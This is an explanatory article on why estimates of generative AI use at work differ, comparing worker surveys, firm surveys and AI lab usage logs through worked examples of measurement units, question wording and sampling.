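# How much workers say they use generative AI, and how this compares with usage reported from AI labs

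## What do figures on AI use at work count?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Most office workers encounter it as an AI assistant, either a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a feature inside their email and office software. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, statistical agencies, polling firms, academic economists and AI companies have published figures on how much people use these tools at work, and these figures differ widely.

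According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, and 16% used it daily. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60% of their work. The gap between the two groups may well be large, but comparing 53% with 60% doesn't measure it, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of work. If every employee in an office used AI for five minutes a week, the office would score 100% on Gallup's measure and close to zero on Anthropic's.

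### One office, many percentages

An invented insurance brokerage has ten employees, each working 40 hours a week. The analyst uses an AI assistant for two hours every workday, mostly to write spreadsheet formulas. Two account managers each used one twice last week, for half an hour at a time, to draft letters to clients. The office manager last used one three weeks ago. A broker tried one five months ago and has not used one since, and the other five employees have never used one. The brokerage pays for two licences, and the rest of the use is on free versions. Last week the analyst started 40 conversations with the assistant, 30 of them about formulas, and the account managers started five each.

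| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Workers who used it in the last year | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Workers who used it in the last month | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Workers who used it in the last week | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Workers who use it daily | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Workers who use it to write to clients, among the eight whose job includes that | 2 of 8 | 25% |
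| Working hours spent using it | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Paid licences per employee | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Conversations about spreadsheet formulas | 30 of 50 | 60% |

Nobody in this office has lied or misremembered. If a researcher asked only the analyst how much of her work involves AI, she might reasonably answer 60%, because she uses the assistant at some point for most of what she produces. But she spends only a quarter of her hours using it.

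Published statistics exist for nearly every row. The best-known US survey that counts firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is conducted every two weeks with a sample of 1.2 million businesses and gives a firm of three people the same weight as a firm of 30,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives for its Survey of Business Uncertainty and weights each firm by its number of workers to estimate the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. The brokerage would add ten workers to that group, including the five who have never opened an assistant. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, Allen (2026) compared these two surveys with a survey of individuals and judged that differences in unit and sample probably account for most of their disagreement.

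The main European source on firms is a survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates across 32 countries. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), so the brokerage would only just qualify. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, publishes the share of its client businesses with a paid AI subscription. If the brokerage cancelled its two licences and everyone carried on with free versions, it would drop out of Ramp's count even though people worked as before.

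In other surveys, workers answer the questions. Gallup polls US employees every quarter. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports on 23,717 of them from February 2026. The Real-Time Population Survey, run online by a group of academic and Federal Reserve economists, covers about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The Census Bureau included questions about AI and 11 kinds of job task in the March 2026 round of its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. For Europe, there is the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey.

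Tasks are harder to count, since no one can answer a questionnaire about thousands of them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who run the Real-Time Population Survey, therefore ask for the respondent's occupation first. They then list the ten most important activities for that occupation according to O*NET, the US government's occupational database. Respondents tick the activities that belong to their job and, among those, the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing the task who regularly use generative AI for it, so people who never write to clients do not lower the rate for writing to clients.

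The same survey provides the main estimate in hours, work hours assisted, which is the share of all working hours in which workers report using generative AI, counting non-users as zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) describes the method. Rather than keep a diary, people who used the technology last week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday, and how long they used it per day: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Their answers give a lowest and a highest possible number of hours, and the published figure is the midpoint.

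At the brokerage, this method overestimates the time spent using AI. The analyst would answer "every workday" and "1 to 4 hours", which implies between 5 and 20 hours a week, with a midpoint of 12.5. Each account manager would answer "more than one" and "15 minutes to 1 hour". If "more than one" means two to four days of a five-day week, that implies between half an hour and four hours, with a midpoint of 2.25. The midpoints add up to 17 hours for the office, a little over 4% of working time, but the true figure is 12 hours, or 3%. If the workers had different habits, the estimate could just as easily be too low.

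Time savings are a separate measure. To estimate them, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, start from a question about how many more hours users would have needed last week without the technology, then divide the total by everyone's working hours. If the analyst said four hours and the account managers said none, the brokerage's time savings would be 4 out of 400, or 1%. This question is harder to answer than the others because respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

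### Over what period, how often, and which AI?

Three rows in the table, for use in the last year, the last month and the last week, differ only in their recall window, the period a question asks about. The window is two weeks in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, but it has been as long as three years in the Annual Business Survey, a longer Census Bureau questionnaire for firms. Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the 2023 edition covered AI use from 2020 to 2022. Longer windows pick up experiments and occasional use, such as for a quarterly report, that shorter ones can miss. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of the workers who said they had used AI for at least one of the 11 job tasks had not used it at all in the previous week.

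Some survey questions don't specify a time period. The core question of the Real-Time Population Survey is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so respondents must decide for themselves whether a single attempt five months ago counts as use. The broker in the example could honestly answer yes or no.

Any use therefore needs separating from routine use, which means use at work a few times a week or more, the level Gallup labels "frequent". Workers may still interpret this threshold differently. The brokerage's rate of routine use could be 10% or 30%, depending on whether the two account managers count two half-hours as "a few times a week".

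Surveys also differ in which technologies they count. Several of the best-known ones ask about artificial intelligence in general, of which generative AI is only one type. The Census Bureau gives firms examples such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition, and its question to households is similarly broad. Executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty choose from seven categories that include robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse that uses sorting robots but no chatbot counts as an AI user, though the survey also yields a separate figure for text generation. The Real-Time Population Survey uses a narrower definition that covers only tools that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and it names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

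The European Working Conditions Survey falls somewhere between the two. Its question is about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", which on its face includes a good deal of ordinary decision-support software. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, still uses the answers to measure generative AI use, arguing that the examples in the question steer people firmly towards chatbots and similar tools. That seems fair, but it means that a comparison with the United States depends partly on how people interpret those examples.

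A survey that defines AI broadly would report higher use than an otherwise identical survey that defines it narrowly, but respondents can report only the AI they notice. Goldschlag gives the example of machine learning inside specialised software, whose users may not know it is there. A worker whose email program filters spam with machine learning uses AI every day under the Census Bureau's definition, but will very likely answer that they don't use it.

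### Who answers?

Each published percentage is an estimate from a sample, and it depends a good deal on how people were recruited. For a probability-based panel, such as Gallup's, the polling firm draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites those households to join. People volunteer for an online opt-in sample, usually through an advertisement or a website that pays small rewards for completed surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey uses an opt-in panel run by Qualtrics, with about 15 million members. Bick and colleagues pay $5.50 for each completed survey, and the respondent receives 30 to 50 percent of that.

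Researchers then weight the sample to make it match the population. Suppose graduates make up 60% of respondents but only 40% of the workforce, and that 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers use AI. The unweighted sample would show 48% of workers using it. Counting each graduate as two thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half lowers the estimate to 42%. Gallup weights its results to match national figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The Real-Time Population Survey sets quotas for characteristics like these in advance and then uses raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the population on all of them. It also weights by employment and occupation.

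Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured, so if people who answer surveys online for money are also quicker to try a chatbot than others of the same age, education and job, the weighted figure will still be too high. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested the general problem in 2021 with three opt-in samples and three from probability-based panels, using about 30,000 interviews and the same weighting scheme for all six. Pew compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government surveys. The opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6.

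Much of the extra error seems to come from what Pew Research Center calls bogus respondents, who click through as many surveys as they can for the rewards and tend to answer yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Pew had found no simple fix by August 2026 (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). On a yes/no question about AI, these respondents inflate the share who say yes. If 40% of workers use generative AI and 8% of a sample say yes regardless, the survey will report about 45%.

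It would be wrong to subtract five points from the Real-Time Population Survey's estimates on that basis. Its designers screen out low-quality responses, and Bick and colleagues report that its results are close to those of government surveys on matters for which they set no quotas, such as job tenure and working from home. More reassuringly, its figure for ChatGPT use agrees with one from a survey that recruited people by randomly sampling addresses. Probability panels also have this problem, because people can decline the invitation and those who accept are unusually dutiful. All three of Pew's probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points.

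### Two kinds of evidence from the labs

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, publish evidence of two quite different sorts, and neither samples the general workforce.

Some figures, such as the 60% above, come from AI labs' surveys of their own staff. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which produced that figure, respondents estimate what percentage of their work "currently involves Claude" by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. There is no separate answer for zero, so someone who never used Claude would choose the same band as someone who used it for a tenth of their work. None of the large surveys of ordinary employees includes this question in this form.

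The other kind of figure comes from usage logs, the records that software keeps as customers use it, including the text of their conversations. Anthropic (2026) samples Claude conversations every day and uses automated classifiers to label each one by task and by whether it was for work, coursework or personal use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, which leaves out the accounts that employers buy for their staff. A later analysis, OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), counts messages instead, more than 800,000 of them from users in the United States. A conversation of twenty messages counts once when conversations are counted, but up to twenty times when messages are.

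Logs record what people typed, so they do not depend on memory. But they contain nothing about people who do not use the product, as Bick and colleagues note, so they cannot yield an adoption rate. The brokerage's 50 conversations, for example, would not show that the office has ten employees or that five of them have never opened an assistant. Anthropic has also begun to survey its customers and link their answers to their logs, so opinions and usage can be compared for about 9,700 people. It invited a random sample, but only of Claude users, and then dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions in the study period.

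## How many workers use AI, and how often?

About half of US workers use AI at work at least occasionally, a third use it routinely and one in six use it every day. But workers report using generative AI in only about 6% of all working hours, and estimate that it saves them about 2%. Most of these figures come from Gallup's quarterly poll of employees and the Real-Time Population Survey.

### How often employees use AI

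Gallup uses its probability-based panel to survey adults online who work full time or part time for an organisation. Its samples are large for a poll, with 23,068 employees taking part in August 2025, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Respondents say how often they use AI in their role, from daily to never.

In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, including 32% who used it at least a few times a week. That 32% includes the 16% who used it daily. Very few people fall between "a few times a year" and "never". Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, 46% used AI at least a few times a year and 49% said they never did. The other 5% had presumably tried it once or twice, or skipped the question.

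The first three percentage columns in the table below come from Gallup and cover AI of any kind. The last column comes from the Real-Time Population Survey and covers only generative AI.

| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily | Uses generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 35% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
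| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 41% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 43% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | – |

In late November 2026, Gallup's latest wave was still the one from August. The 18 November update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), a web page that tracks adoption surveys, included Real-Time Population Survey results only up to May 2026.

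The share of US workers who used AI daily was 4% in mid-2023, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, and still 4% a year later. It doubled over the next twelve months, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and had doubled again by August 2026.

The share of employees who use AI occasionally, meaning at least a few times a year but less than a few times a week, rose from 10% in mid-2023 to 21% in mid-2025. This share is the first column of percentages minus the second. Since then, it has stayed between 20% and 22%, while any use and routine use have each grown by 13 points. The totals don't show how individual workers' use changed, but the most likely explanation is that many occasional users became routine users while a similar number of people new to AI became occasional users.

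Daily use also varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Since the fourth quarter of 2025, daily use had risen by 13 points in technology (from 31%) and eight points in professional services (from 16%), compared with four points among employees as a whole.

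Outside these industries, AI use is common but mostly occasional. In late 2025, between 41% and 43% of employees in healthcare, manufacturing, government and social services used AI at least a few times a year, according to Kemp. Retail had the lowest share, at 33%, and 10% of retail employees used it daily.

Industry figures cover all employees, so the technology figure includes receptionists as well as programmers. Kemp's comparison of jobs that people could reasonably do from home with jobs that they could not is more informative about desk work in general. In the remote-capable jobs, 66% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 40% at least a few times a week and 19% daily. In the other jobs, the shares were 32%, 17% and 7%. AI use was also more common among senior staff, at 69% of leaders, 55% of managers and 40% of employees who manage nobody. Kemp attributes this partly to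 leaders more often having office-based jobs.

Another Gallup study, carried out with Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund, found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. "At least weekly" includes everyone who uses AI "a few times a week", so the figure should have been higher than 32%. It may be lower because the study took two years, and some of the answers date from when fewer people used AI.

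### The Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey has about 5,000 respondents a quarter, far fewer than Gallup's poll, and draws them from an opt-in panel. Bick and colleagues try to make up for this by copying the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They use its questions on jobs and demographics, word for word where practical, and ask the same sequence of questions to determine whether a person counts as employed. They also run their survey at about the same time of the month. This lets them compare their sample with the government's much larger one and weight it to match.

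In the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming also try to remove careless respondents. They drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers. Qualtrics staff then remove around 10% of responses because they look suspicious. The weights make the remaining sample match the government survey on 48 characteristics and combinations of characteristics, such as education by gender.

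*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024, working-paper version) also takes the format of its main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", from a government survey. The 1984 Current Population Survey included almost the same question about computers, and the format was reused so that the two technologies could be compared. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC launched, 25% of workers said they used a computer for their job.

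In May 2026, 45% of employed adults aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI for work, up from 33% in August 2024, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). The 2024 figure is revised. The working paper, which pooled the August and November 2024 surveys, had put use at work at 26%.

The revision followed an experiment with question order. The researchers had always first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions about it. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some people to a new version in which the first question was whether they used it. In the new version, 88.4% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% in the old one, and reported use was also higher. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people had said they had not heard of it because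 they guessed this would shorten the survey. They therefore adjusted the 2024 results, which raised reported use by five to six percentage points.

On the revised series, adoption grew by about 12 percentage points in under two years. Comparing the original 26% with the latest 45% would overstate that growth as 19 points. The experiment shows that reversing the order of two questions can change the measured adoption rate by almost as much as a year of actual growth.

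### Why one survey has 45% and the other 53%

The two headline figures differ partly because one is from May and the other is from August. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reported 52% for the second quarter of 2026, when both surveys were in the field, which leaves a gap of about seven points to explain.

Some features of the Real-Time Population Survey should make its figure the higher of the two. It leaves out workers aged 65 and over, and in 2024 people over 50 were much less likely to use generative AI than younger workers. Its online volunteers may also be more comfortable with technology than the average employee, although checks against other surveys suggest this effect is small. Correcting for these features would widen the gap, so something else must more than offset them.

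Gallup's figure may be higher partly because it asks about AI in general, which includes people who use, say, a forecasting tool but no chatbot. Its answer options probably matter more. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a report every quarter can choose "a few times a year", but may well answer no when a survey asks whether they use generative AI for their job.

The figures for recent use support this explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. Only another 6% said they used it for their job but had not done so that week. In Kemp's figures for the same quarter, 22% of employees used AI less than a few times a week. Some of them will have used it in any given week, but the group is so much larger than the 6% that it must include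 many people whom the yes/no question would miss or who use other kinds of AI.

About 55% of workers in the Census Bureau's household survey said they use AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* That is close to Gallup's 53%, and both surveys ask about AI in general rather than generative AI alone. Differences between surveys may therefore come more from who is counted as a user than from how common AI use is.

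Surveys differ on whether the use of generative AI for work is rising. One by Hartley and colleagues, listed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that it has fallen recently. But Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey, which use different samples and questions, both show increases in every quarter since mid-2025, so a real national decline looks unlikely.

### From users to hours

The 39% figure counts a worker who used generative AI for ten minutes last week the same as one who used it all day. The survey's estimate of work hours assisted by generative AI accounts for this difference.

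Respondents choose from broad bands, so their answers give only a range for the share of working hours spent using generative AI. Before the revision for question order, Bick and colleagues put that share at 1.3% to 5.4% across all workers in November 2024. A larger sample would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the bands.

The published series, which takes the midpoint, rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. TechInformed, citing St. Louis Fed economists, reported that it was 5.2% as recently as January and February. A rise of more than a percentage point in one quarter would be surprisingly fast, and some of it may be noise.

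In the series by Bick and colleagues, users estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken them without generative AI, choosing from bands that range from less than one hour to more than four. By these estimates, generative AI saved 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.17% in the second.

These percentages are easier to understand when applied to 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total.

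| Measure, second quarter of 2026 | Share | In a group of 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | 45 workers |
| Used it for work last week | 39.2% | 39 workers |
| Working hours in which they used it | 6.3% | 252 hours |
| Working hours it saved | 2.17% | 87 hours |

The 87 hours saved per week average out to 52 minutes for each of the 100 workers. All of that time was saved by the 39 who used generative AI last week, so the average per user is about 2 hours and 13 minutes. They used it for around 6.4 hours each, or an hour and a quarter per workday. These averages assume that users and non-users work equally long weeks. In 2024, users worked slightly longer weeks than otherwise similar workers, so the percentages per user are a little too high.

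Workers' estimates of the time they save vary a good deal around the average. Bick and colleagues found that in November 2024, a third of the people who had used generative AI in the previous week thought it had saved them an hour or less, and a fifth thought four hours or more. Among those who used it every workday, a third thought it had saved them four hours or more.

Nearly all the growth in the national totals came from having more users. In November 2024, 26.4% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and it saved 1.41% of all hours. That is about 2 hours and 8 minutes per user in a 40-hour week, only five minutes less than in spring 2026. Time spent using it also rose only slightly, from about 6.2 hours per user to 6.4. FRED Blog interprets the rising series as evidence that more workers are trying generative AI and that existing users "are leaning on it more heavily".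 The first part is clearly right, but the averages give little support for the second.

This result may miss some increases, for two reasons. New users probably start with light use and pull down the average, so experienced users could be doing more with AI without the average rising. Some increases also fall within a single band. A worker who goes from an hour and a half a day to three and a half stays in the same band, as does one whose time savings grow from five hours a week to fifteen. Gallup does find heavier use. Half of routine users now use AI daily, up from about 42% in mid-2025.

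Workers' estimates of the time they save imply that an hour of AI use saves about 21 minutes, which seems plausible. Bick and colleagues made a similar calculation for late 2024, giving more weight to better-paid workers, and concluded that generative AI raised productivity by 30% during the hours in which people used it. Several randomised experiments that measured output directly found an average increase of 27%. The similar results are some evidence that the overall size of the effect is about right, but they don't show whether any individual answer is accurate.

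Bick and colleagues point out that if employers don't know a task now takes less time, workers may take some or all of the 52 minutes saved as leisure on the job instead of doing more work. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing since they began using AI, although most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

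### Why another survey finds savings of 11 hours a week

Some surveys report far larger time savings. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is published by Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, and is based on a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It reports that 87% of these workers use AI at work and that AI saves them roughly 11 hours a week, nearly 13 times the 52 minutes in the Real-Time Population Survey.

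Much of the difference comes from who took part. The index covers only "digital workers", people who work at least 30 hours a week and do most of their work on a computer or with digital tools. This mostly excludes cleaners, nurses and drivers, who bring down the national average. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that even among digital workers, their sample leans towards senior staff, the technology sector and people who already use AI.

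In December 2025 and January 2026, at about the time of Glean's survey, Gallup found that 46% of all US employees used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 66% of those in remote-capable jobs. This suggests that Glean's restriction to desk workers accounts for roughly half of the gap between Gallup's 46% and Glean's 87%. The rest must come from other features of the sample and from the questions.

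For time savings, the fairer comparison is with the 2 hours and 13 minutes per user in the Real-Time Population Survey, since nearly everyone in Glean's sample uses AI. Glean's figure of 11 hours is still five times as high. The wording of the question matters more here than the sample. Glean's figure is for time saved "through automation", and workers in the same survey said that AI automates 27% of their work output. Since 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, the two figures may well be the same estimate in different units. But automating 27% of output doesn't necessarily save 27% of the time. If an assistant writes a quarter of someone's documents, and those are the routine ones that used to take ten minutes each, it has saved much less than a quarter of the week.

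Automation also creates work. Hinds and colleagues found that workers spend 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools background information, checking the results and fixing mistakes. If respondents did not subtract this time when they reported saving 11 hours, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The Real-Time Population Survey avoids this problem by asking how much longer the same work would have taken without generative AI. The hours people worked already include time spent correcting a chatbot, so their answers measure the net saving.

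That would leave Glean's figure at about twice the average for users in the Real-Time Population Survey, which is not surprising because Glean's sample uses AI so heavily. The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time these workers spend on AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week, including time spent learning the tools and building automated workflows. The answer bands could explain some of the remaining difference, because a respondent to that survey who believed generative AI had saved 11 hours could only have answered "more than four".

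## Why do surveys of firms disagree?

Surveys of firms differ even more than surveys of workers. In his Federal Reserve note, Allen compares three US figures for late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force, according to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job.

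Earlier surveys and surveys outside the United States show similar spreads. An earlier Federal Reserve review of 16 surveys, which Allen builds on, found that estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. For Britain, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 49% of businesses used AI in 2025. The paper's own survey put the share at 61% in early 2025 and 71% by the following winter.

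Allen considers differences in unit and sample most important, but he also discusses how the surveys word their questions, how much respondents know, and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others. The Census Bureau has published enough detail to check his main explanation, which accounts for less of the gap than he suggests.

### Counting firms or counting their workers

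Suppose a town has 100 firms, of which 90 have five workers each and 10 have 250 workers each. Among the small firms 15% use AI, and among the large ones 60% do. (This produces half a firm, which is impossible but keeps the percentages exact.)

| | Firms | Workers | Firms that use AI | Workers at firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 450 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| Large firms | 10 | 2,500 | 6 | 1,500 |
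| All firms | 100 | 2,950 | 19.5 | 1,567.5 |

A survey that counts each firm once would report an adoption rate of 19.5%. An employment-weighted survey, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, would report 53%, because the firms that use AI employ 1,567.5 of the town's 2,950 workers. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many people use AI. If only one person at each of these firms used it, fewer than 1% of the town's workers would be users.

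Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. More than half of all firms have fewer than five employees. The Census Bureau's headline rate therefore mostly reflects small businesses, and large firms, which use AI more, hardly affect it.

Employment weighting also helps to explain why the Survey of Business Uncertainty gives a higher figure than the survey of workers. Firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, employed 54% of the labour force in November 2025, while 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Allen attributes much of this gap to the weighting, which seems right because the 54% includes people at these firms who don't use the technology.

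Weighting firms by employment explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. From November 2025 to early 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI to its survey. About 117,000 businesses answered them, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, a difference of 14 points out of the 60-point gap.

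The larger share of large firms in the Survey of Business Uncertainty also explains little of the gap. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI. Even a sample made up entirely of such firms would have a rate less than half of 78%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where use is most common, the employment-weighted rates in the supplement were still only 60% to 70%.

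The Survey of Business Uncertainty has a rate of 69% when each respondent's firm counts equally. The two surveys would differ widely even if they sampled the same sizes of firm and weighted them the same way, so most of the gap must come from the questions and the people who answer them.

### How the Census Bureau changed its question

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first, and about 10% did by late 2025. From 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked instead whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions", keeping the two-week window and the examples. The reported rate immediately rose to 17%.

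The Bureau deliberately kept the old question narrow, to measure AI that was part of how a firm produced things and not, as it has since put it, simple tasks like drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's documentation on problems found in interviews with respondents. Some didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services, so they assumed the question didn't apply to them. Others answered no at first but later in the interview described ways they used AI.

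The effect of the new wording varied by industry. According to Allen, the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points) but by 47% in professional services (10.6 points). This is probably because a manufacturer can easily separate production from office work, and the old question did not cover office uses such as a sales team using a chatbot. For a consultancy, writing a report is the service, so more of its AI use already counted under the old question.

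Readers of the old series could also have drawn the wrong conclusion about large firms. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart based on Census data in which AI use at firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) extended the chart with newer data. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms was around 30% by February 2026 and 41% by October.

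The new series gives a better idea of actual growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, puts the share of all firms using AI at 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, a rise of about seven points in less than a year. The rise would be nearly 15 points if measured from the 10% at the end of the old series, but half of that would come from the change of wording. The growth began among larger firms, as use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 at firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly at smaller ones.

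The Bureau then changed the question again. Because of an executive order, since 19 October 2026 it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The question also gives new examples, including generating marketing material, writing code and answering customers. The reported rate was 24.2% in the first results with this wording and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks to 1 November and were the latest available in late November. The unfamiliar name may have made some people less likely to report use, and the more recognisable examples may have reminded others of something they use, but there is no sign of a jump like the one in 2025.

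### One question or a list?

Even the broader Census question gives a much lower figure than the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which shows executives seven types of technology and asks which their firm currently uses. Lists remind people of things they might otherwise overlook. An executive who would not think of AI when asked about "business functions" may tick "visual content creation" because the marketing team makes pictures with AI. "Currently" is also vaguer than "in the last two weeks", so the answers may include more occasional use.

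The Survey of Business Uncertainty's list includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, but these can't account for the whole gap either. Weighted by employment, use of large language models alone is 54% in that survey, well above the 32% for AI of any kind in the Census supplement. Asking in more detail seems to raise reported use, since the St. Louis Fed points out that the Census Bureau has found higher rates when it asked firms about a longer list of technologies or business functions.

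Allen suggests that the Census figure may also be low because firms still think the question is about substantial use, given its earlier wording. If so, the effect should have worn off by now, because the Bureau replaces its sample every year and firms that joined in 2026 never saw the original question.

Who answers for the firm also matters. About 70% of respondents to the Survey of Business Uncertainty are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, and Yotzov and colleagues argue that such people have good reason to know what their firm is doing with AI. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of those who filled in the Census form answered "do not know" to the AI question. Even if all those firms had used AI, the Census figure would have been only about 29%.

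The effect of unapproved use by employees, often called shadow AI, is harder to assess. Early surveys found a fair amount of it, and managers can't report use they don't know about. Allen doubts that shadow AI still causes much of the disagreement, since so many executives now say that their firms use AI. That argument works for the executives' survey but is weaker for the Census, in which most firms still report no use.

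He also thinks that social desirability bias has probably changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT came out, many companies worried about security, so admitting to using it could look careless. More recently, senior leaders have been under pressure to show that they use AI to become more efficient. This pressure would push up the 78%, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When workers use AI and their firm does not

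The Census supplement included questions about what workers do with AI as well as about the business. In 23% of firms, workers used AI in their tasks, mostly for writing, analysing documents and finding information, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%.

Bonney and colleagues find that some firms have workers who use AI but report no use by the business, and that the reverse also happens. Goldschlag helps to explain the first group by distinguishing formal use, which a firm builds into its processes, from informal use, which individual workers take up as they see fit. In the invented brokerage, an account manager drafts a client letter with a free chatbot. Her employer could reasonably say that workers use AI for writing but that the business does not use it in sales, finance or any other function, because the firm has not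 bought anything or changed how the work is done.

Conversely, an online shop might pay for an automated agent that answers customers' questions on its website and for software that forecasts demand, while none of its staff prompts an AI assistant. The shop uses AI in two business functions, but none of its employees would report using AI in a survey.

Firms that use AI tend to use it for only a few things. The supplement listed 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). A firm that uses AI only to write advertisements counts as an adopter, just like one that uses it in all 15 functions.

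The supplement's 41% is the same as the share of workers who use generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, which is a sign that something is missing. If 41% of workers use generative AI, the firms where they work must employ more than 41% of the workforce, unless everyone at those firms uses it.

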